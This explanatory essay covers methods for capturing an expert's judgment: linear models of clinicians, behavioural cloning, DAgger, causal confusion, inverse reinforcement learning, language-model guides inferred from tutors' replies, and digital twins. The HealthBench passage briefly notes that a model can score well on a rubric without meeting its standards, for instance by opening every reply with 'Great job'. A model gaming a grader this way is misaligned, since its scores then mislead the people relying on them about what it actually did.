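Goldberg's averages for the whole sample were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.241, and the second is 0.08 × 0.888 × 0.638 = 0.045. The inputs are rounded averages, and the sum of the two terms, 0.286, is close to the 0.28 that Goldberg reports for the typical clinician.

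The model of the judge is a weighted sum, so its Rₛ is 1 and the second term is zero, leaving an accuracy of G·Rₑ = 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.313. Replacing the clinician with the model loses the 0.045 of accuracy that came from insights a weighted sum cannot express, but gains 0.072 because the model applies the clinician's weights the same way every time.

Goldberg attributes the gain to removing human unreliability, such as the effects of boredom, fatigue and distraction. But Rₛ may also be low because the clinician follows a steady habit that a weighted sum cannot represent. If that habit is unrelated to the truth, it adds nothing to C, and dropping it makes the model more accurate. This is good for patients, but it makes the model a less faithful copy of the clinician.

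Telling the two causes apart requires the expert to judge some cases twice. Hoffman had two people rate the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information, then repeat the ratings several days later. The weighted sum predicted virtually all the repeatable variation in one judge's ratings. For the other judge, 17.7% of the variation remained unexplained after Hoffman allowed for inconsistency, so this judge was probably doing something systematic that the sum missed. Ordinary files seldom contain the same case twice, so an organisation that wants this check has to arrange it before the expert leaves.

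### How much the expert's weights matter

Goldberg's result suggests that regression extracts something valuable from the expert. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this by replacing the experts' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each cue, so that a better examination score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They put the cues on a common scale, drew random weights 10,000 times for each task, and averaged the accuracies. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

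| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

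Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, and equal weights did better in every row. Weighted sums are not very sensitive to the choice of weights. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate 0.80. Dawes concludes that people know what to look for but are poor at combining the information. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had noted did.

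This is a problem for an organisation that is losing an expert, because the weights are the easiest part to recover from the files but add the least accuracy. The ability to look at a biopsy and record the right features is more valuable. The regression uses those features as inputs, so somebody still has to supply them after the doctors retire.

Weighted sums with different weights often give similar totals, so overall correlation is also a lenient test of how faithfully a model reproduces an expert's judgment. Suppose one expert uses X + 2Y and another uses 2X + Y. Their totals are close when the two cues point the same way, but diverge when the cues conflict. If X is 2 and Y is −1, for example, the first expert's total is 0 and the second's is 3. People would often consult an expert about just these conflicting cases.

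Larger collections of studies support the general finding, but the gains are smaller for experts. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. Judges' accuracy averaged 0.55 and that of their models 0.64, though the models' figure was calculated from the equation, not measured on new cases. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) The models' advantage was smaller when judges had more expertise and when they had to work out the cues for themselves. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which judges could learn from feedback. Models beat judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks. Their average advantage was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. The margin of error for experts includes zero, so it is safest to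 conclude that a model roughly ties with an expert. A tie would satisfy many organisations that would otherwise have no expert at all.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Yoav Ganzach reanalyzed the ratings Goldberg had used and found structure that the weighted sum had missed. His *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) adds a measure of scatter, meaning how widely the scores within a single patient's profile differ from one another. For example, the invented profiles 60, 60, 60 and 50, 50, 80 have the same sum with equal weights, but only the second has any scatter. A clinician who thinks one alarming score is enough will rate the second patient as more disturbed, while one who wants every score to be raised will choose the first. Ganzach's models fitted the clinicians' ratings better than the linear model did, and the patterns made psychological sense. He argues that earlier researchers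 had found little of this kind because they lacked good nonlinear models.

Ganzach's finding is compatible with Goldberg's, because a weighted sum may still predict the diagnosis better than the clinician does even if it describes the clinician imperfectly. But Ganzach's finding undermines the inference from a weighted sum's good fit to the conclusion that the expert's reasoning is simple. Some of the clinicians' shared habits were also mistakes. *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment* (Ganzach, 2000) reports that, in the same data, clinicians gave too much weight to signs of illness compared with signs of health. A model of the clinicians' judgments copies that bias too.

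Rare but decisive cues are a harder problem, because a better formula may not help. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg will rightly ignore the prediction. D's readiness to doubt the test was a similar exception. If "extremely low" meant the bottom sixth on each of the two scores, and the scores were unrelated, only one profile in 36 would qualify. Few of those would otherwise have earned a high rating. If the furnace operator held back any batch that smelled of sulphur, and this happened twice in 500 batches, a model that left out smell could still match the operator's decisions on 99.6% of them.

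Defenders of formulas reply that people see "broken legs", or exceptions that justify overruling the formula, too often. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's simple formula because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better. Clinicians who overrule a formula whenever it looks wrong may well lower their accuracy. This reply is about accuracy, but an organisation that wants to know what its expert would have done needs the expert's exceptions, whether or not they were wise. It is more likely to learn them from an interview than from a regression.

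The most serious gap is information that the expert used but nobody recorded. Hoffman gave his judges only the numbers that went into the formula, because otherwise he could not have measured how they used those numbers. Experts at work can use other information too. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.13 where judges had to infer the cues and 0.03 where experimenters supplied them, and they suspect that the judges were using information the researchers did not know about. C also averaged higher for experts (0.17) than for novices (0.03).

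When the files omit a cue the expert used, regression gives its weight to other cues that correlate with it, so the formula doesn't show that anything is missing. Hoffman discusses a judge who estimates students' intelligence from their school record and ignores their fathers' IQs, which are on the same sheet. If the judge's estimates correlate 0.8 with the school record, and the school record correlates 0.7 with the father's IQ, the estimates will correlate 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with the father's IQ. A regression that includes both cues correctly gives the father's IQ a weight of zero. If the files omit the school record, the father's IQ receives a weight of 0.56 (with both variables on a standard scale), and a reader of the formula would conclude that the judge relied on it. Similarly, if the furnace files had listed the supplier but not the colour of the flame, regression would have produced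 the supplier rule with a perfect fit. Researchers in imitation learning call a closely related mistake causal confusion.

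## Learning from recorded expert actions

A model of the judge predicts verdicts on separate cases, but many experts take a series of actions, each of which changes what they face next. A driver who steers slightly to the left, for example, sees a slightly different road a moment later. Behavioural cloning does not account for this. It is a form of supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer, here the expert's recorded action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the method back to 1964 and reports that, with careful engineering, it has worked well on several practical problems.

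Supervised learning can be expected to give good results only if the program meets the same kinds of cases in use as in training. A program trained to copy an expert's actions can end up in different cases because of its own actions. For example, one bad turn may take a driving program to a part of the road where the expert never drove.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of a clone's errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the task has T steps, and the clone departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations the expert would have met. The argument runs roughly as follows:

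1. The chance that the clone makes its first mistake at step t is at most ε.
2. That mistake may lead to a situation unlike any in the record, where training gave the clone no guidance. At worst, it gets this step and every later one wrong, which makes T − t + 1 mistakes.
3. Adding up over all the steps gives at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 expected mistakes, which is never more than εT².

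With an error rate of 1%, the expected numbers of mistakes are:

| Steps | If mistakes do no further harm | If the clone never recovers | Bound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

In the worst case, a clone that matches the expert on 99% of the filed cases may therefore get more than a third of a long task wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example that comes close to this, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. At the same 1% error rate, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, even though a second mistake can cancel the first.

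Errors compound only when decisions affect later situations. A program that sexes chicks has T = 1, because its decision about one bird does not affect the next. A program that adjusts a furnace through a whole shift, or treats a patient over several days, is much more vulnerable to compounding errors.

### DAgger and the need for a living expert

Ross and his colleagues proposed a repair called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

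1. The expert performs the task, and a clone learns from the recording.
2. The clone performs the task, and the researchers record the situations it gets into.
3. The expert says what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. The researchers add these answers to the old recordings, train a new clone on everything, and return to step 2.

One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, with a person demonstrating how to steer. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all very similar and hardly ever showed how to get back from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the program never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Its clone often got stuck against obstacles, where the expert had never been, and learned to get free with DAgger.

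Under DAgger, the expected total error can grow in proportion to T instead of T squared, provided the expert could recover quickly from the clone's mistakes. But step 3 requires an expert who can still answer questions. Old recordings are no substitute, because the questions are about situations the expert was skilled enough to avoid. The expert also has to answer many of them. Each lap of the racing game produced about 1,000 images, so the program that never fell off the track had learned from about 15,000, most of them from laps driven by clones. An organisation that wants to correct a clone this way should run a rough version, in simulation or under supervision, while the expert still works there. If colleagues answer the questions later, the clone will partly learn their judgment instead of the expert's.

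Compounding errors are still a problem for robots, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as a standard remedy. Ross and Bagnell's bound counts each step as right or wrong, but a robot arm is always slightly off, by an amount that can grow. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that this error can double at every step, which would turn a gap of 0.1 millimetres into about 10 centimetres after ten steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that errors compound less severely when the robot chooses from a fixed set of actions, but it cites a proof that no change to the learning procedure can rule out exponential growth for continuous movements.

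Action chunking is one partial remedy that does not require going back to the expert. The program looks at the situation once and commits to several actions before looking again. The 2026 paper on chunking shows that a program gets the same benefit if it chooses an action at every step but bases each one on an earlier situation, so the benefit does not come from making fewer decisions. Either way, the program drifts less but still has no information about what the expert would do after a drift.

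Better recordings may not solve the problem either. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning got much worse on longer tasks, while DAgger declined less. It compares this result with earlier work in which cloning held up well, and suggests that the more fundamental cause is the learner's inability to represent the expert's way of deciding, rather than a shortage of examples. For example, a model trained only on pictures could not fully represent the decisions of a furnace operator who judged partly by smell.

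### Mistaking an effect for a reason

A clone can also fail by relying on a feature that the expert ignored. De Haan and his colleagues describe two clones of the same design that learn to drive from the same video, except that the dashboard is covered in clone B's copy. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so clone A learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until somebody brakes. Clone B drives well because it learned to brake from the view through the windscreen.

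This is causal confusion. The brake light is a surface pattern like the furnace's supplier code, except that the expert's own action produced it. Such patterns are common in recordings of continuous work, because each action an expert takes leaves traces and usually resembles the next one. As with the furnace files, testing on held-back film does not expose the mistake.

The researchers reproduced the effect in five simple control tasks and video games by showing the clone the previous action, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen. Every clone had almost no error on demonstrations held back from training. But the clones that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the performance of those that did not, or never matched it. In the game Pong, the clone that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves better than the other clone but played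 worse.

Wang and colleagues found the same reversal in a realistic driving simulator, in an experiment that de Haan's team reproduces. They compared a clone that saw the car's recent path with one that did not.

| | Without recent path | With recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-back actions (perplexity) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance driven | 269 | 145 |
| Interventions | 1.30 | 2.94 |
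| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

Anyone choosing between these clones by how closely their answers matched the expert's would have picked the one that crashed nearly twice as often. De Haan's team infers causal confusion from this pattern, though Wang and colleagues did not attribute the result to it. The inference is reasonable but less direct than the evidence from De Haan's own experiments, where the team planted the misleading feature.

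Their remedy starts by training one network that can act on any subset of the available features. Flame colour and supplier code alone would give four subsets (neither, either one, or both). The 30 features the team used for Pong give over a billion, so the method estimates how much each feature helps on its own instead of trying every combination. The team then looks for the right subset in one of two ways. They can ask the expert about situations where the subsets lead to the most disagreement, much as an engineer might ask the furnace operator about an orange batch from supplier A. Or they can let the program act and see which subsets earn the best score.

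On the two simplest tasks, both versions found the true causes. The version that asked the expert needed far fewer questions than DAgger, which took hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other to do as well. On the video games, asking the expert did not help, and only the version that used the score succeeded. That version can run without an expert, but it selects the clone that performs best, which may not be the one most like the expert. Many expert decisions also cannot be scored quickly.

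Later methods avoid questioning the expert, but they have other requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) works from recordings alone, because it assumes that the misleading feature is the previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) needs control over how each run begins, and its tests covered only two simple tasks.

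*GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as a common problem in training neural networks. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and will then fail when somebody moves the bowl. To address this problem, *GABRIL* records where people look while they demonstrate the task and uses the recordings in training. An organisation could collect such recordings cheaply before an expert leaves. They would show whether the furnace operator ever looks at the supplier code, but not whether the operator uses it, and they would not capture what the operator smells or feels by touch.

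### A collapsed lung and its treatment

A program that gives single verdicts is also at risk. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, using labels taken from radiologists' written reports. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. Like the brake light, the drain is a result of the expert's decision, because a doctor inserts it after a radiologist diagnoses the collapse from the air around the lung.

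The researchers measured how often the network gave a higher score to a random X-ray with a collapsed lung than to a random one without. It did so 87% of the time overall, 94% for patients with drains and 77% for patients without them. Guessing would give 50%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a drain tends to shrink the collapse and make it harder to see, so the treated patients were probably not just easier cases. The network did worst on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

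### Inferring what the expert wants

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the expert's aims instead of copying the expert's actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person specifies a reward, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The inverse method starts from the expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. If a furnace operator's recorded actions were explained by a reward for sound metal, a program could use that reward to adapt to a new furnace instead of only repeating the operator's old movements.

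*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods for inferring the reward an expert pursues from recorded actions. A common method assumes that experts usually, but not always, choose the better action, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a taxi driver's minutes in traffic and miles of motorway. The program starts with guessed weights, calculates which routes they would produce, and compares the total of each feature with the total on the driver's real routes. If the real routes contain more motorway, it raises the weight on motorway and repeats the process until the totals match. An early version correctly predicted nearly 80% of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes that researchers had held back for testing. Google has since applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips and improved the quality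 of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

A program can predict an expert's actions well without having found the expert's real aims. Amin and Singh (2016) give three reasons in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If every action earns the same reward, any behaviour is optimal. Doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is optimal. Two quite different sets of rewards can also make the same behaviour optimal.

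Experts who value different things can act identically until conditions change. Suppose that opening a damper takes 1 unit of effort, turns an orange flame yellow, and produces sound metal. Leaving it shut takes no effort but spoils the batch. An operator who values sound metal at 10 will open the damper, because 10 − 1 is better than 0. So will an operator who cares nothing for metal but values a yellow flame at 10. Then the plant changes its fuel, and batches fail even when the flame is yellow. The first operator stops opening the damper because it no longer produces sound metal, while the second keeps opening it to get a yellow flame.

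Rawat and Rust give the general rule. Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in situation s, β the weight on the future relative to the present, and h any function that gives each situation a number. The reward

r(s, a) + β × (expected value of h in the next situation) − h(s)

leads to exactly the same behaviour as r, as long as actions keep their usual effects. (In the example, β is 1, and h is 10 for a yellow flame or sound metal and 0 otherwise.) Hoffman's two formulas for a judge agreed on every possible case, but these rewards can lead to different actions once the plant changes. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments settles the reward up to a constant. Once again, somebody has to arrange this while the expert is available.

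Experts' beliefs are as hard to infer as their aims. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that has learned how well each of two treatments works. Its patients then start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two explanations of the disease fit everything the AI has done and seen, but they favour opposite treatments for these patients. The paper is about AI systems, but its argument does not depend on how the decision-maker works internally. It also shows that past behaviour sometimes rules out certain decisions, even when it can't identify which one the decision-maker will choose.

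### Aims and biases

All this assumes experts are good at getting what they want. Suppose the furnace operator passes more doubtful batches near the end of a shift. The operator might be tired, or might sensibly value finishing on time. A program meant to serve the operator's aims should correct for tiredness but respect the wish to finish.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's preferences. They model a person as a reward, which represents the preferences, and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Even knowing exactly what the person would do in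 every situation would therefore not reveal their preferences.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner, and give three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The operator wants nothing and just acts this way.
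- The operator's only wish, at every moment, is to do exactly what the operator does.
- The operator wishes to do anything else and fails every time.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Any explanation has to contain that description in some form, so none can be much shorter. Simplicity also cannot separate a sensible account of someone from its reverse, in which the person has the opposite aims and acts against them. Choosing between explanations therefore requires what the paper calls "normative assumptions", such as that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want.

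Critics reply that the same argument would apply to physics, where someone could "explain" the history of the universe just as simply by writing all of it into the laws of nature, yet physicists still use simplicity to choose between theories. They add that a sensible account of a person could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate that person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments against this and call their claim a conjecture. The criticism does not resolve the point about reversed aims, though one modest assumption about human competence would. The two sides still disagree about how much else one has to assume.

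Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few assumptions are enough to infer a person's aims from their actions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the researchers already know the aims in some of the tasks. Using simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, they trained a neural network to imitate the planning and then worked back to the aims. This did better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned much less accurately than an exact method, and that loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, programs would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

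How much the theorem matters depends on what the copy is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that if the purpose is imitation, the inferred aims need not be the real ones as long as they help with imitation. A plant's managers can ignore the theorem if they only want the operator's usual verdicts on the usual batches, but not if they want a program to pursue the operator's aims better than the operator did, or in conditions the operator never met. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which a wrong model of how people choose led to large errors about what they wanted, and a more accurate model reduced those errors.

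Old files can also be hard to learn from because they may include years when the expert was still learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the aims of someone who acts badly at first and then improves. They prove that some methods work under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that no method can be guaranteed to work in other cases.

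An organisation could avoid some of this guesswork by asking the expert to mark which old decisions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgments of their own rationality change with how the question is phrased, so the marks would not be final. The marks would still let the organisation tell many lapses from deliberate choices, which it cannot do from the files alone.

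## Language models built from experts' words and work

Regression needs an expert's cases as columns of numbers, and behavioural cloning needs a record of every action. Most experts leave neither, but they do leave letters, case notes, marked-up drafts and perhaps an interview transcript, all of which a language model can process without conversion. Engineers use this material in four main ways, each of which takes something different from the expert.

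With written guidance, the expert or an interviewer writes instructions, and the engineer includes them in the prompt for every case. This captures what the expert can state. With retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation, the engineer stores documents or transcripts as short passages. For each question, a search program finds the passages closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt. These can include remarks that nobody turned into a rule. With inferred rules, a model reads the expert's past decisions and writes the guidance itself. The expert doesn't have to explain anything, but the guidance then relies on the model's explanation of those decisions instead of the expert's.

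Engineers can fine-tune a model on the expert's past answers, which is behavioural cloning with text in place of steering movements. Or the expert can write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring answers, and the engineers can train the model by rewarding answers that score well. HealthBench, a test of language models that OpenAI published in 2025, uses rubrics to score replies in 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians helped to create it. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points, and a language model checks which criteria a reply meets. A rubric records the expert's standards for a good answer, which may be easier to state than how to find one. But a model may be able to score well without meeting those standards. For example, if a tutoring rubric rewards acknowledging the pupil's effort, a model can earn the points by opening every reply with "Great job".

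### Rules and transcripts from interviews

Siemens, the German engineering company, has software that tries out many versions of a design, such as a car battery, to find one that is, for instance, both light and strong. Engineers then have to plot the results, and few of them know which plots are informative. Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert Domain Knowledge?*, describe an agent that does this for them. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, in this case writing the code for a plot.)

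The team interviewed two specialists for 60 to 90 minutes each. The software specialist's first rule was to check whether the search had converged, meaning its results had settled. The visualisation specialist said a plot of the search's history should show no more than two quantities, with a solid line for one that had converged and a dashed line for one that had not. The team turned the if-then rules into short programs and put the design principles in the prompt. They compared this system with a language model that could retrieve code examples but had none of the experts' rules. Twelve evaluators scored the plots from 0 to 3.

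| Task | Agent with experts' rules | Retrieval only |
|---|---|---|
| Car battery, parallel plot | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Car battery, relation plot | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Car battery, history plot | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| Electric motor, history plot | 3.00 | 0.42 |
| Suspension arm, relation plot | 2.50 | 1.42 |
| Average | 2.60 | 0.85 |

The history plots show why the rules helped. Without them, the model put 14 quantities on one axis, whose range was so wide that the motor's curve looked flat. A couple of hours with two experts therefore supplied knowledge that the code examples had not. The agent also applied the rules more consistently than some people did. An engineer who had to show convergence drew every line solid, whether or not the quantity had converged.

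The paper describes its method as codifying tacit knowledge, but the two experts stated their rules outright, and the team could use them without interpretation. The agent fell short where experts went beyond the rules. One expert's plot showed that an unusual battery design used aluminium for most of its parts and no glue. The agent's version was easier to read than the retrieval-only plot, but the agent could not detect outliers. In another plot, an expert coloured the designs by material, which drew attention to a cheap steel option among lighter aluminium ones. The agent's plot was less insightful. The 12 evaluators' scores compare the agent only with the retrieval-only model, so they do not measure how close it came to the experts.

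Retrieval can also draw on the experts' own words. In *Retaining explicit and implicit knowledge with RAG-enhanced Generative AI*, Miliaev, Hinkelmann and Eisenbart (2026) describe such a system, which they built for the purchasing department of a large European engineering company from transcripts of debriefing interviews with experts. They report that workshops confirmed its effectiveness. Participants can judge whether an answer is useful, but they may not notice what the expert forgot to mention. The surgeons who described an emergency operation left out a third of it even when an interviewer prompted them. Such omissions remain a problem whether a person or a language model asks the questions. Retrieval lets a successor read the passage behind an answer. But if a buyer asks about a kind of crisis that the expert never discussed, a simple search still returns the nearest passages, and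 the model may write a confident answer from them.

### Rules inferred from tutors' replies

Cho and colleagues tried to avoid the limits of interviews by using a model to infer guidance from experts' behaviour. Their data came from Wang and colleagues (2024), who collected 700 short extracts from maths tutoring with children in the first to fifth grades. Each extract ends with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Wang's team then asked expert teachers what they would have said instead. In one extract, the pupil answers that Mike has 10 cookies left after eating 3 of his 4. The novice praises the attempt and awards a point. The expert also praises it, but then suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three Mike eats.

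Wang's team had also used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors, and developed a three-step guide. The tutor infers the type of error, such as a guess or a careless slip, chooses a strategy from a list, and then identifies the intention behind it from another list.

Cho's team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write three rival guides. For the first, it received 320 of the extracts, with the novice's and the expert's reply to each mistake. For the second, it received the same extracts but had to write exactly three steps, as in the interview guide. For the third, it could draw only on its training, which had ended before Wang's team published their guide. GPT-4o wrote each guide ten times because its answers vary.

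In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to pupils' mistakes in 122 new extracts. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 on usefulness, caring and how human they sounded, and the researchers averaged the three scores. In the second experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths read three worked examples, and some also read one of the guides. Each person then replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored their replies on usefulness and caring, and the researchers subtracted these scores from the scores for experts' replies to the same mistakes.

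| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guide | Novices' replies: gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.843 |
| Written by GPT-4o without extracts | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Based on interviews with four experts | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| Inferred from 320 extracts, three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| Inferred from 320 extracts, any number of steps | 0.716 | −0.088 |

In the first experiment, the unrestricted guide inferred from extracts beat the interview guide by 0.246 points on a 10-point scale, a modest but statistically significant difference. In the second, novices who used the unrestricted guide scored slightly higher than the experts, but the margin of error runs from −0.784 to 0.607, so the novices may have been somewhat better or somewhat worse. The 0.517-point difference between the two guides is more certain.

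### Does the better guide explain the experts?

The experiments measured whether a guide led to replies that a model rated highly. A guide can do that without describing how experts think, so the results don't establish the claim in the paper's title, that language models can explain experts better than experts can explain themselves.

The experts' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than GPT-4o's replies with no guide, and 0.675 lower than its replies with the best guide. A perfect copy of the experts would therefore have scored well below GPT-4o with that guide. The guide may have led GPT-4o to apply the experts' habits more consistently than the experts did, much as Goldberg's formulas did with clinicians. It may also have led GPT-4o to do things that the experts don't do. The scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

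The scoring is a weakness because GPT-4o wrote the guides, wrote the replies in the first experiment and judged all the replies. To check the scores, Cho's team repeated the scoring with Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, and got broadly the same results. Eight people with tutoring experience also rated 40 replies. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall and 0.79 for caring, but only 0.54 for usefulness, which should matter most for learning. No pupils read the replies, so nobody knows whether pupils would have learned more from them.

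Most of the guide's advantage over the interview guide was in its scores for caring. In the first experiment it scored 0.448 points higher on caring and 0.170 higher on usefulness, though the difference in usefulness was not quite statistically significant. Among novices it scored 0.818 higher on caring. Their overall gain of 0.517 is the average of the two qualities, so the gain on usefulness must have been about 0.22, which was not significant either.

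The wording of the guides may explain much of this. Under the guide inferred from extracts, tutors begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement. In the interview guide, encouraging the pupil is one of many strategies. About 60% of the replies written with the inferred guide opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% for the guide that GPT-4o wrote without extracts. GPT-4o's guide also recommended a supportive tone, but only in its last steps and in vaguer terms. Cho and colleagues suggest that position and concreteness made the difference. If so, someone could improve the interview guide by rewriting it as direct instructions, without learning anything new about experts. Researchers put the interview guide into its final form, so not all of its defects are evidence of what experts cannot say.

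The inferred guide also contains advice that the extracts could not have shown. It tells tutors to have the pupil explain the concept back, to check that the correction worked. But each extract ends with the expert's first reply, before the pupil responds to any correction. GPT-4o probably added that step from general teaching advice in its training data.

Cho's team varied the number of extracts from one to 320 to test whether the model had only copied the experts' style. With one to three extracts, the resulting replies scored higher than the novices', but their scores were unstable and at best close to the experts'. With enough extracts, the replies consistently scored higher than the experts', and the scores then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the model was learning how the experts made decisions, but the results also fit copying, because a model might need more than three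 examples to pick up a style. Better evidence against copying is that GPT-4o had only the written guide, and none of the experts' replies, when it answered new pupils.

The team also tried replacing the inferred guide with two sets of general tutoring tips from American colleges, two sets of tips on correcting students' writing, and versions of the writing tips with mathematical terms substituted. The inferred guide beat the original and adapted writing tips by 0.21 to 0.59 points. It beat the general tips significantly only in a later run that used all 420 training extracts. On usefulness alone, it beat the two sets of general tips by 0.40 and 0.60 points, so it contained something about teaching maths that they lacked.

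The model-written guides' advantage over the interview guide need not have come from the experts. The most direct evidence that the experts' replies mattered is the 0.284-point advantage over the guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing them. When the researchers repeated the first experiment with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the guides inferred from extracts still beat the interview guide. However, the three model-written guides did not differ significantly from one another, so reading 320 expert replies made little detectable difference to the scores for these models. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the interview guide worked better than any guide the model wrote.

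An organisation could still use this method, because it costs little and produces a guide that people can read. The expert should review the guide before leaving, while someone can still ask which steps the expert really takes. Comparing the strategies chosen in each reply, such as drawing a picture or asking a question, would test fidelity better than comparing scores. Even then, a model might follow the guide in its stated reasoning but decide in some other way.

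### Copies of named people

The tutoring guide blends many teachers into one, but other projects try to reproduce a particular person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer question 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then built an agent of each person by putting the interview transcript in a language model's prompt, and both the person and the agent answered questions from a long-running survey of social attitudes.

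The agents gave the same answers as the people they were modeled on about 69% of the time. When those people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's main result of 85%. Agents that had only demographic facts such as age, sex and race scored about 71% by the same calculation, so much of the agreement did not depend on the interview.

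Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues reported less favourable results in a later test, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). They built "digital twins", models of individual people, from long questionnaires that those people had already completed. Across 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with the people's at only about 0.2 on average. Detailed personal data helped predict how people differed from one another, but only slightly improved predictions of a particular person's exact answer. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

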